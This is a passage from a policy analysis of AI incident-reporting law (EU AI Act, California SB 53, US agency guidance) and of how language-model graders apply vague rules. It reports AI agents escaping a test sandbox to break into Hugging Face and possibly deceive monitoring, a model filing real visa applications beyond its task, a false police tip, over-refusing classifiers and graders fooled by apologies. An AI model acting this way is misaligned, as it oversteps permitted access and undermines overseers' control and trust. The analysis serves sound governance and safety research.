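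**Infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.** Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so this outcome would be easier to establish if the agents had copied users' personal data. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that most of the recent attacks by AI agents exposed no such data. This is the only outcome on the list without the word "serious", so a small leak of personal data might qualify even when a large break-in that exposed none does not.

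**Serious harm to property or the environment.** A break-in to a computer system harms property only if "property" includes data or the security of the system. The word may cover only physical things, because it comes from product safety law, where damage to property usually means physical damage, such as a burnt kitchen. The EU's 2024 directive on liability for defective products also lists the destruction of data separately from damage to property, which would be unnecessary if property included data. However, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property in its article on the right to property, so European lawyers sometimes use the word for intangible things.

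Even under the wider meaning, the harm would have to be serious. Under the Commission's draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk systems, companies should consider how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A company applying this guidance could conclude that an agent that copied a very valuable secret file had not damaged any property.

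The Commission has also said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, though Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance isn't binding. Signatories to the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed in 2025, also commit to sending a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Neither document can amend the Act, but a signatory that ignores the Code loses its easiest way of showing that it complies with the law. OpenAI therefore had a good reason to report the breach however "property" is interpreted.

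"Cybersecurity breach" most naturally suggests an attack on the developer, such as the theft of a model. It could also cover an attack by a model, as happened at Hugging Face. A regulator would presumably want to hear about both, but a company that wanted to stay silent could choose the narrower reading.

### Wording and purpose

European lawyers have standard methods for disputes like this one. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists literal interpretation, based on the ordinary meaning of the text; systematic interpretation, based on the surrounding text and related laws; and teleological interpretation, based on the text's purpose.

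A literal reading favours a company that doesn't want to report, because Article 3(49) lists four outcomes and doesn't mention cybersecurity. The comparison with the liability directive is a systematic argument that also supports that company's position.

The purpose of the duty supports the opposite conclusion. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the Commission says the parallel reporting duty for high-risk systems is meant to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable swift intervention and build public confidence. A regulator can't detect a risk early if it learns about escaping agents only after one has hurt someone.

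A law's purpose can help a court choose between two meanings of "property". It is harder to see how it could make "leads to" cover harm that might have followed but didn't. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and a court may hesitate to uphold a fine that depends on stretching a definition. So the purposive argument is a better reason to amend the Act than to punish a company under its current wording.

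Commentators disagree on whether OpenAI had to report its breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, holds that it did, but that future incidents may not be reportable. Fischer and Presta think OpenAI's obligation is still unclear.

OpenAI did make a disclosure to the AI Office, which judged it insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as the first test of how the EU will enforce its AI rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. The investigation may not settle the meaning of Article 3(49), because the AI Office could criticise the content of a report without deciding whether OpenAI had to submit one. Only the EU's Court of Justice can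 give a final interpretation, and it will do so only if someone brings it a case.

### Two other incidents

OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own messages. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026), a consultant, goes through the four outcomes and can't place the wiki incident under any of them. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, no published account mentions a breach of fundamental rights law, and messages on an abandoned website are far from serious harm to property.

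OpenAI filed a serious incident report anyway. The Commission confirmed this in September 2026 but didn't say when the report arrived or which article OpenAI filed it under. Hennis suggests the company had little to gain from a narrow reading, because it had just admitted it needed to disclose more. The Code also states that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

By contrast, an incident at RubyGems, a public repository of software for the Ruby programming language, went unreported. Harmful code in such a repository can spread to many other programs before it damages anything, and until then it is hard to fit under any of the four outcomes. Such code would be more useful for a regulator to know about than a wiki full of messages.

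*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* asks how anyone can assess the threshold for "serious" uniformly. These cases suggest that companies don't yet do so. The number of reports a company files with the AI Office will partly reflect its willingness to report, so a company with many reports may be more open than its competitors rather than more dangerous.

### California's "critical safety incident"

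SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Harm required | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm on a catastrophic scale | No |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
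| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | None, but the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed |

The thresholds for harm are uneven. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, but a theft of weights or a loss of control is reportable if it causes any "bodily injury". If a frontier model running a warehouse robot escaped its operator's control and cracked a worker's wrist, the developer would have to report it, and a bruise might also be enough. The developer wouldn't have to report a foreign government's theft of the same model's weights until the theft led to an injury.

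One could try to widen the definition by appealing to its purpose, as in Europe. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) describe timely reports as essential for informing authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and an emerging risk has not yet injured anyone. Ziosi and colleagues also describe SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks before lawmakers decide on further rules.

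But this argument is weaker in California than in the EU, because the legislators chose the narrow wording deliberately. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) records that they limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", and that they narrowed the bill in several ways to address its opponents' concerns. A court that ignored the requirement of harm would undo a compromise that helped the bill pass.

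### Testing the breach against the fourth category

Only the fourth category could cover the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena test the breach against each element of that category and find every match uncertain.

Under the definition, the model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents got past a control and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information. But an agent can get past a control without deceiving the person who set it up, just as a burglar can climb through a window instead of posing as a plumber. The agents may have hidden what they were doing, or they may have just used every available means of completing the task. Arnold and Llerena, writing soon after the breach, noted that public reports didn't show which.

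Even with complete logs, people could disagree about whether an agent was deceptive. Some would say an agent deceives only if it intends to create a false belief, and they would then have to decide what counts as intent in an agent. Others would count any action that makes a monitoring system record something false. The second definition is easier to apply, but it would also cover an agent that deletes an old log file to free up disk space.

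The incident must also occur "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The breach began during an evaluation that OpenAI had designed to elicit hacking, but not to elicit deceiving the developer to escape its controls. Whether the breach meets this condition depends on which of the two "this behavior" means. Deceiving the developer fits the grammar better, because the phrase refers back to the deceptive techniques, and Arnold and Llerena also think that the condition is arguably met. The exception makes sense when a developer is testing whether a model will lie, because the developer shouldn't have to file a report each time it does.

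Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. The breach injured nobody and cost little money, which is far short of mass casualties. Better autonomous hacking makes a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models.

The phrase also doesn't specify a baseline. The breach might show an increased risk compared with the previous model, with what OpenAI believed the week before, or with a world without such a model. In one sense the breach revealed a risk without increasing it, because the agents could do the same things the day before. If "demonstrates" means providing evidence of a risk that people had underestimated, the breach is much more likely to qualify.

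All of these elements have to hold at once, which makes the category narrower than it looks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a court would be 60% likely to find deception, 80% likely to find that the evaluation wasn't designed to elicit it, and 30% likely to find a materially increased risk. If the three judgements are independent, the probability that the law requires a report is

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 14%.

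The judgements probably aren't independent, since evidence that the agents had planned to mislead OpenAI would make both deception and a greater risk more likely. But a company could still make a respectable argument for saying nothing.

California officials said that the breach did not meet the mandatory reporting threshold, according to Fischer and Presta's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Fischer and Presta add that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the threshold so far. New York and Illinois will apply essentially the same definition from the start of 2027, so they will have the same gap.

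Arnold and Llerena object that the fourth category gets things in the wrong order. A government asks for incident reports to find out whether a model deceived anyone and whether the danger has grown, but SB 53 requires the developer to answer those questions before it knows whether it has to report.

The deadlines raise a similar difficulty because it can be unclear when a developer discovered an incident. A Californian developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A company that notices a strange log entry on 1 March but concludes only on 10 April that an agent had deceived it could argue that it discovered the incident on the later date. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police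 in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, which was a few days after detection but more than two months after the tip.

### Describing what the agent did

A different kind of definition would avoid most of these judgements. One appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance that the US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) Under the guidance, an agent causes a "control incident" if it does something significant that nobody instructed it to do, and in doing so gets around the rules or safeguards that its operator uses to limit the task or to keep people in charge. It doesn't matter whether the actions affect anyone outside the company.

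The Hugging Face breach fits this definition easily. The isolated environment was a control that limited the task, and nobody appears to have told the agents to leave it. An investigator can reach this conclusion without deciding whether the agents were deceptive or how likely a catastrophe has become.

The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment causes a control incident without hacking anything. If an outsider plants instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the action isn't the primary cause of a control incident.

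The definition still leaves borderline cases. Hoefer describes a model that Anthropic had told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. Nobody had told the model to use the real form, and Hoefer thinks this looks like a control incident. But people could disagree about whether 20 useless applications are "significant".

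They could also disagree about which policy the model broke. The agencies include "implicit" policies, which is sensible because no operator can write down everything an agent should leave alone, but somebody then has to work out afterwards what the operator would have wanted. Suppose an employee asks an agent to tidy a shared folder and the agent deletes a colleague's unfinished draft. Some people would say it broke an obvious unwritten rule, while others would blame the instruction.

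A drafter could get closer to a purely observable trigger with wording such as "an agent entered a non-public computer system that its operator had not listed in advance". The company's logs would usually show whether that had happened. This wording covers the break-in at Hugging Face but not the visa applications, because anyone can reach a public web form. It also misses dangers unrelated to computer access, such as help with a biological weapon. A law would therefore need several triggers of this kind.

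Arnold and Llerena would keep deception and loss of control as sufficient but not necessary reasons for a report. They would also require reports of information that is unexpected, indicates advanced abilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, or shows a failure of safety or security. These criteria match what a government wants to learn, but "unexpected" is a poor word for a legal duty. A company could always claim that it had expected the behaviour, and this would be hard to disprove.

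### Near misses and the example of aviation

GovAI recommends that reporting laws also cover near misses. The reason, Hoefer explains, is that near misses can show investigators what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident shows what failed once. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for companies to consider near misses when they identify risks and update their safety documents, as Hennis points out, but the AI Act doesn't mention near misses and companies don't have to report them.

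A near miss is harder to define than an accident because someone has to decide how close to an accident an event must come to count. The American agencies define a near miss as an occurrence that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. Almost any bug in the software around an agent could meet that definition.

Aviation has dealt with the same problem for decades. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets out how countries investigate aircraft accidents. It defines a "serious incident" as one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident, and it explains that the two differ only in the result. "High probability" is no clearer than SB 53's "material" risk. But an attachment gives a list of examples, which include:

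- a near collision that required one of the aircraft to manoeuvre out of the way
- a take-off from a closed runway
- fire or smoke in the passenger cabin
- a pilot who becomes incapacitated during the flight
- so little fuel that the pilot has to declare an emergency.

A pilot or an investigator can recognise any of these without estimating a probability. The list isn't exhaustive, so an event that nobody foresaw can still count under the general definition. Annex 13 defines "serious injury" in a similar way, with a list that includes more than 48 hours in hospital and any broken bone except a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose. A passenger with a cracked wrist therefore has a serious injury, even if it heals by itself.

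A similar list for AI agents might include copying a model's weights to another computer, switching off a monitoring system, using a password that nobody gave the agent, and continuing after a command to stop. These events would leave traces in a log, although a capable agent might be able to erase them. The general definition would still cover cases the list missed.

The comparison with aviation is limited because aircraft do much the same thing on every flight, and investigators have studied enough crashes to know which events tend to come before them. Nobody has comparable records for AI, so the first list of examples would be partly guesswork. It might include events that don't matter and leave out the ones that do. It would probably need frequent changes, whereas an aviation authority can rely on its list for years.

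### Who can change the definition

Arnold and Llerena therefore want lawmakers to give an agency a narrow power to refine what companies must report. Some events will become less interesting once people understand them, and events that no legislature anticipated will occur. Without this power, California has to pass a new statute whenever it wants to add an example.

The history of SB 53 suggests that this will meet resistance. According to the California State Assembly, the July 2025 version let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer". Legislators later removed that power as they narrowed the bill. The power would not have extended to the definition of an incident.

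Companies can fairly object to a duty that an agency can widen whenever it likes. Allowing the agency to add examples to an open list, after a public consultation, would address most of that objection. The legislature would still control the general definition, and developers could see from each new example how the agency understood it.

### Protecting those who report

A clear definition doesn't help much if companies have good reasons to avoid reporting. Hoefer notes that a candid report describes what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. These details help prevent the next incident, but they are just as useful to a prosecutor or someone who wants to sue the company.

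The European Commission's reporting template for these models repeats that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That stops anyone from treating the report itself as a confession, but it gives no protection against the facts in it. GovAI suggests going further by testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which give some legal protection to a company that reports early and candidly. American pilots have a similar arrangement. If they report an unintentional rule breach to a system run by NASA within ten days, they can usually avoid a penalty, unless the breach involved a crime or an accident.

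Such protection needs limits when the reporter is a large company rather than a pilot. If a report gave complete immunity, a developer could run dangerous tests and escape liability by reporting them afterwards. Protection from fines for reporting late or misjudging whether an event met the definition seems much easier to justify than protection from victims' claims.

The California Legislature exempted incident reports from requests under the state's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. According to CalMatters (2025), state legislators and the governor can see the reports, though passages that companies consider trade secrets may be blacked out.

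Keeping incident reports secret encourages companies to be candid, but it also makes a vague definition harder to apply. When a court decides what counts as a vehicle, everyone can read the decision and use it in the next case. If nobody outside the government can see which incidents companies have reported, each developer has to guess which incidents the others consider critical. The yearly summary could reduce this problem if it included short, anonymous descriptions of incidents that the office had accepted as critical and of some that it hadn't.

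### The case for a narrow definition

A wide definition creates work for everyone and can make the important reports harder to find. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and that an agent goes outside its instructions in one task out of 10,000. That makes 100 events a day, or 36,500 a year. If an official needs two hours to assess each report, this company's reports will occupy about 46 people full time. If only 20 of the events a year reveal a serious weakness, the officials will read more than 1,800 reports for each one that matters, and after a few months they may stop reading carefully.

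The developer's engineers also have to write those reports, perhaps while they are still trying to contain the incident. A company that must report everything it notices also has a reason to look less closely. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar effect when a duty to report depends on risk assessments that the law doesn't require, because a company can then avoid the duty by doing fewer assessments.

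These are good reasons not to require a full report of every uninstructed action, but they don't justify SB 53's injury requirement. If one in 1,000 of the 36,500 events involved entry to someone else's private computer system, a duty to report only those would produce about 37 reports a year. The company could log the others and send the regulator totals every few months. Arnold and Llerena recommend periodic, aggregated reports of this kind, and a brief initial notice when a full report would interfere with repairs. The AI Act already allows an incomplete first report for high-risk systems, according to Taylor Wessing.

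Wide definitions of incident and harm cause fewer problems when they trigger only a light reporting duty. Arnold and Llerena would therefore reserve the narrower categories for more demanding disclosures.

### California's plans for a new definition

California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, asked officials to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws within two months. One change they had to consider was a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large developers had recently reported.

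That instruction is useful because drafters can test any proposed wording by checking whether it covers the known incidents. But a definition built around last summer's break-ins may not suit the next kind of incident. For example, an agent might stay in its test environment and persuade an employee to run a program for it. "Loss of control" is also vague. OpenAI's agents did things that OpenAI had tried to prevent, but if the company could still switch them off at any time, some people would say it never lost control.

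The state published its recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would expand incident reporting, make the state rather than companies set baseline safety standards, and require independent testing during model training, development and deployment. Developers would also need verified procedures for shutting down models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

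The shutdown power would apply to "dangerous" models, and a mistake about that word would do far more harm than an unnecessary incident report. If legislators used one definition for both the reporting duty and the shutdown power, either the duty would miss early warnings or the power would cover too much. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027.

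## Having a language model apply a vague term

A developer whose agents carry out a million tasks a day can't ask a person whether each one caused serious harm. It will probably ask a language model, an AI model that reads and writes text, and the model will have to call the cracked wrist either serious or not. A vague term can reach a model in three places:

| Where the term is used | Who settles a borderline case | What record remains |
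|---|---|---|
| A principle used in training | The model that compares answers during training | Its preferences, without the reading of the principle behind them |
| An instruction to a grader (a model that judges outputs) | The grader, afresh each time | A verdict, sometimes with an explanation |
| A classifier's cut-off score | Whoever sets the cut-off | A number in the settings |

### How a written term takes effect

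The best-known way to train a model on written principles is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. As He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe it, the method works roughly like this:

1. A model answers requests designed to provoke harmful replies.
2. A copy of the model criticises each answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle, and the model revises the answer.
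3. The developer trains a new model on the revised answers.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a model judges which of the two fits a randomly chosen principle better.
5. The developer uses these preferences to make the favoured kind of answer more likely.

Models settle the borderline cases in steps 2 and 4. If the principle is "minimise harm", a model may count only physical injury in one comparison and include humiliation in the next, and nobody records which reading it used. Legislators leave behind reports and debates that a court can consult, but He and colleagues find no equivalent in this process. People choose the principles, but Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) object in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that these people mostly work for the developers and face little public scrutiny.

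A language model used as a grader receives a written policy and an output, and classifies the output as compliant or not. If the developer keeps the grader's explanations, a reviewer can at least look for bad ones. But an explanation such as "the injury is minor because it heals in five weeks" doesn't show that another run of the grader might have treated five weeks as a long time.

A classifier usually produces a score, and the system blocks anything above a cut-off. If a question about drug doses scores 0.6, a cut-off of 0.5 blocks it and a cut-off of 0.8 lets it through. The engineer who picks the cut-off therefore decides the case, perhaps without having thought about what "harmful" means. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, report that a classifier protecting Claude Opus 4 blocked a request for a study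 plan in synthetic biology, which they considered harmless. A student refused in this way can't see or challenge the cut-off.

### Five models read the same rules

In their opening anecdote, He et al. told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a lockdown. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 kept them locked in the lift for their own safety.

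The main experiment used 56 rules adapted from principles in Anthropic's published constitution. Five openly available models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. On 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree in more than half of the conversations. On the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to agree in more than 85%.

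These figures look worse than they are, because the five models count as disagreeing if even one gives a different answer. If each model independently departed from the usual answer in only 15% of conversations, at least one would do so in about 56% of them (1 − 0.85⁵). Still, a developer normally uses one model to apply a principle, and that model could be the one that gives a different answer.

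The models also differed in how broadly they read a rule. The researchers asked each model for a narrow reading and a broad one, picked out the conversations where the two readings led to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict the model gave when it wasn't told how broadly to read the rule. All five leaned towards broad readings overall, but most gave a narrow reading to a rule against offending any non-western cultural tradition. A drafter therefore can't assume that a model that reads one rule broadly will read another the same way.

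Some of this disagreement occurs even when the same model judges twice. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports how often models agreed about which of two answers a principle favoured, when both judged that the principle applied. Two different models agreed 72% of the time, and one model agreed with its own earlier verdicts 80% of the time. Changing the model therefore added about eight percentage points to the 20% disagreement rate found with a single model.

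### When a specification asks for two things at once

A model specification sets out how a developer's models should behave. Zhang and colleagues looked for requests on which these specifications give poor guidance. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that set one value against the other. In one request, a manager about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that cloud computing will halve IT costs.

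Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 scenarios, and another model scored how far each answer favoured or opposed each value, from 0 to 6. At least two models differed greatly on over 220,000 of the scenarios, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000.

The four companies have different aims, so differences between their models don't show that any one document is unclear. The results for five OpenAI models, which share a specification, are more informative. Three graders (Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole specification and voted on whether each answer followed it. They faulted all five answers in 9.7% of the scenarios where the models differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where the models behaved alike. If five quite different answers all seem to break a specification, perhaps no answer could satisfy it. The researchers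 did find requirements that conflict, such as assuming that users have good intentions and withholding risky information.

The graders often disagreed with one another too. Across 5,000 answers, Claude found fault with 48%, o3 with 36% and Gemini with 37%. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42 on these deliberately difficult scenarios. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because nothing in it was false, but Claude failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. One more sentence in the specification could settle whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

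No grader was always the strictest, so a developer can't correct for a grader's strictness by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Claude accepted an explanation of how banks assess loans, but o3 rejected it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice.

### Legal words and the wording of the question

Some American judges have consulted chatbots about the ordinary meaning of legal words. One asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", because a contractor's insurance covered only landscaping. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such answers are stable. It gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and asked about each in nine ways, for example by putting "no" before "yes" in the question or by asking whether the model agreed that the person was *not* covered.

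Of the resulting 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same conclusion under all nine wordings. The test was harsh, since some questions contained double negatives that confuse people as well, and several models were small or had no training in following instructions. But even without the four wordings that caused the most trouble, the models were consistent only a third of the time. GPT-4, the strongest model, gave the same answer to at least eight wordings in about half of the disputes.

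The researchers also had answers from about 30 people for each dispute. At best, GPT-4's scores predicted the majority view 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time. In one dispute, the policy covered sudden leaks of water inside the home, and paint had leaked from an artist's cracked bathtub. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered this, but GPT-4's answer strongly favoured coverage.

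The researchers needed the human answers to choose the cut-off that gave the 83%. They scored each dispute by the probability that the model gave to "covered" minus the probability that it gave to "not covered". The cut-off that best matched people's views was −0.25 for GPT-4 and −0.63 for a small model called OLMo, rather than the seemingly natural zero. A company that replaces the model behind its classifier and keeps the old cut-off may therefore change its rule without noticing.

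### An apology can make an answer look safe

A language model's safety grades can also depend on features that have nothing to do with safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models as graders. One test paired an answer with a copy that began with an apology. For example, a chatbot says it is sorry and can't respond, then writes the requested tweets promoting a conspiracy theory anyway. The two versions are equally harmful, so a grader should call it a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always rated the apologetic version safer, while Command R tended to rate it less safe.

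The effects were smaller but still important when graders compared answers from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's answers changed by 15 percentage points how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred that model. Swapping the order of the answers changed Claude 3 Haiku's preferences by 29 points. Longer wording made almost no difference. Larger graders agreed with people more often than smaller ones, but they weren't reliably harder to sway.

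The graders agreed with the majority of human raters 62% to 71% of the time. Even a much higher figure wouldn't prove that a grader detects harm, because if most of the safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a grader can score well by detecting apologies.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of outputs could raise the share of harmful ones that a grader missed by 24 percentage points. Deliberate attacks made some graders classify every harmful output as safe. All these graders are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. A developer can easily test a grader by adding an apology to outputs that people have already judged harmful and seeing whether its verdicts change.

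### Rewriting the rule

He and colleagues tried to remove disagreement by rewriting five of the rules. One model proposed ten new wordings at a time. A second model judged difficult conversations under each wording, using 12 methods of interpretation adapted from law, such as reading words narrowly or according to their purpose. The program kept the wording that produced the least disagreement and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. The researchers also trained a model to revise rules, rewarding it for agreement and small edits.

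They measured disagreement by entropy. If *p* is the share of the 12 verdicts that say "complies", the entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

This is 0 when all 12 agree, about 0.41 when one dissents and 1 when they split evenly. Averages over 5,000 new conversations fell sharply for all five rules, including these three (shortened here):

| Original rule | Entropy | Revised rule | Entropy |
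|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, family and property rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe them | 0.096 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who compared these versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a literal reader could say that a chatbot supplying a pancake recipe breaks the original first rule, because the recipe does nothing to oppose torture. The recipe plainly complies with the revised rule. Since few conversations involve torture, this change may explain much of the improvement. The new rule is probably closer to what the drafter wanted, but it no longer requires a model to speak against cruelty. The 12 "interpreters" were also one model following 12 instructions, so the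 low entropy doesn't show that other models would agree.

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco wrote a long, separate definition for each category of harmful content, with required elements, exclusions and worked examples. The harassment definition runs to more than 300 lines. When models from different companies disagree on how to label a conversation, an AI model traces the disagreement to a passage in the definition and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects.

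Long definitions produced the best results on recent models. With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 ordinary conversations. With the long definitions, leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on fewer than 3 per 1,000, and the largest reduction in disagreement was 57-fold. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, still disagreed about ten times as often as the leading ones. Disagreement was low with both kinds of definition partly because most of the conversations were harmless.

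People had more trouble than models applying the long definitions. On a set of 392 test conversations, three human raters disagreed about non-violent crime at a rate of 301 per 1,000, compared with 84 for three models. For harassment, the rates were close, at 43 for the raters and 38 for the models. The raters often assigned a conversation to a single category, although the instructions told them to decide each category separately. This is a good reason to let models do the sorting, but users who want to avoid breaking a rule against harassment can't be expected to master 300 lines that trained raters couldn't.

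### Fixing a method or adding decided cases

A developer can also leave the rule unchanged and tell every model how to interpret it. He and colleagues gave their five models 12 methods of interpretation, one at a time, for the five rules they had disagreed on most. For every rule, the models disagreed most, or nearly so, when they had no method. Nearly every method reduced disagreement over the rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

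*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes Hart on the limit of this remedy: canons of interpretation "cannot, any more than other rules, provide for their own interpretation". A grader told to read "serious harm" according to its purpose still has to decide whether the cracked wrist counts.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* recommends supplementing principles with cases that people have decided, drawn from different cultures and settings. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) uses Hart's park to explain the philosopher John Horty's theory of how such cases constrain later ones. Suppose a court bans a moped because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for recreation. The court has ranked danger above recreation, so a later court must also ban a motorised scooter that is just as dangerous. An ambulance has an emergency function, which no court has yet weighed, so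 the next court is free to decide either way.

The same could work for injuries. If a panel rules that a fracture needing surgery is serious even though it healed in four weeks, the need for surgery counts for more than quick healing, and a grader should treat the next such fracture the same way. The ruling doesn't help the grader decide about a user who became depressed after talking to a chatbot. Heydari and Leowald expect the open area to shrink as decisions accumulate. It probably will for familiar injuries, but not for the unforeseen cases that concerned Waismann.

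Developers can also train models on cases. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that models trained for safety only on code-like rules can become too strict and less helpful, and proposes training them to reason from examples of right and wrong behaviour. Cases also help the drafter, because each one records who decided what. However, a model may generalise from the wrong feature of a case, as a human reader may.

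### Polling several models and asking people

Taking a majority vote among different models cancels out some of their biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got their best results with a panel of three models, chosen partly for their opposite biases. Its verdicts were much harder to sway than those of most single graders, though apologies and the order of answers still had some effect.

Voting can't remove a mistake that all the models share. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models which conditions in a rule a fixed check could settle, such as "logs are retained for twenty-four months", and which needed judgement, such as "the disclosure is adequate". They disagreed about 65% of the conditions taken from the EU AI Act. When all four called a condition in a regulatory text checkable, they were right 97% of the time. On the working rules of a deployed AI agent, this fell to 83%,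 because the models made the same mistakes. (The correct labels for the real rules came mostly from another model, so these figures are approximate.)

This finding also affects the most obvious remedy, sending difficult cases to people, because someone or something has to notice that a case is difficult. If a model wrongly classifies the adequacy of a disclosure as something a simple check can settle, no person will see the case.

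There are better ways to tell whether a model needs help than asking it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a content moderation system that judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who wrote the policy, who can then clarify the policy. This check misses mistakes that the model repeats under every paraphrase, so reviewers should also see a random sample of the cases where the verdicts agree. If 2% of those verdicts are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain about four mistakes.

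### Whether agreement is worth having

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the aim of making models agree. They argue that He and colleagues treat disagreement as noise, when it often reflects several reasonable moral positions. People, like the models, disagree about what benefits humanity. If all five models had given the same verdict, it would still have rested on one contested view that no one had defended, and this would have been harder to notice.

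Rhodes provides evidence that models can agree more with each other while becoming less accurate. Adding a decision procedure and worked examples to the instructions raised kappa between pairs of models on regulatory text from 0.20–0.50 to 0.55–0.69. But accuracy was 57.7% with the longer instructions, compared with 88.8% without them. Berlin and Swanda's long definitions brought the models' labels closer to those of human experts, so added detail doesn't always make labels less accurate. A developer has to check the labels against people's decisions to know whether the detail helped.

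He and colleagues accept that a consistent reading may not be the one the rule's author intended, and they don't want to remove all ambiguity. But they argue that courts can tolerate vague rules because judges publish reasons and other judges review them, and neither happens when a model is trained. Consistency also makes mistakes easier to correct. If a grader always calls a five-week fracture minor, a reviewer who disagrees needs to find the error only once, but there is no settled reading to criticise if the verdict depends on how someone phrased the question.

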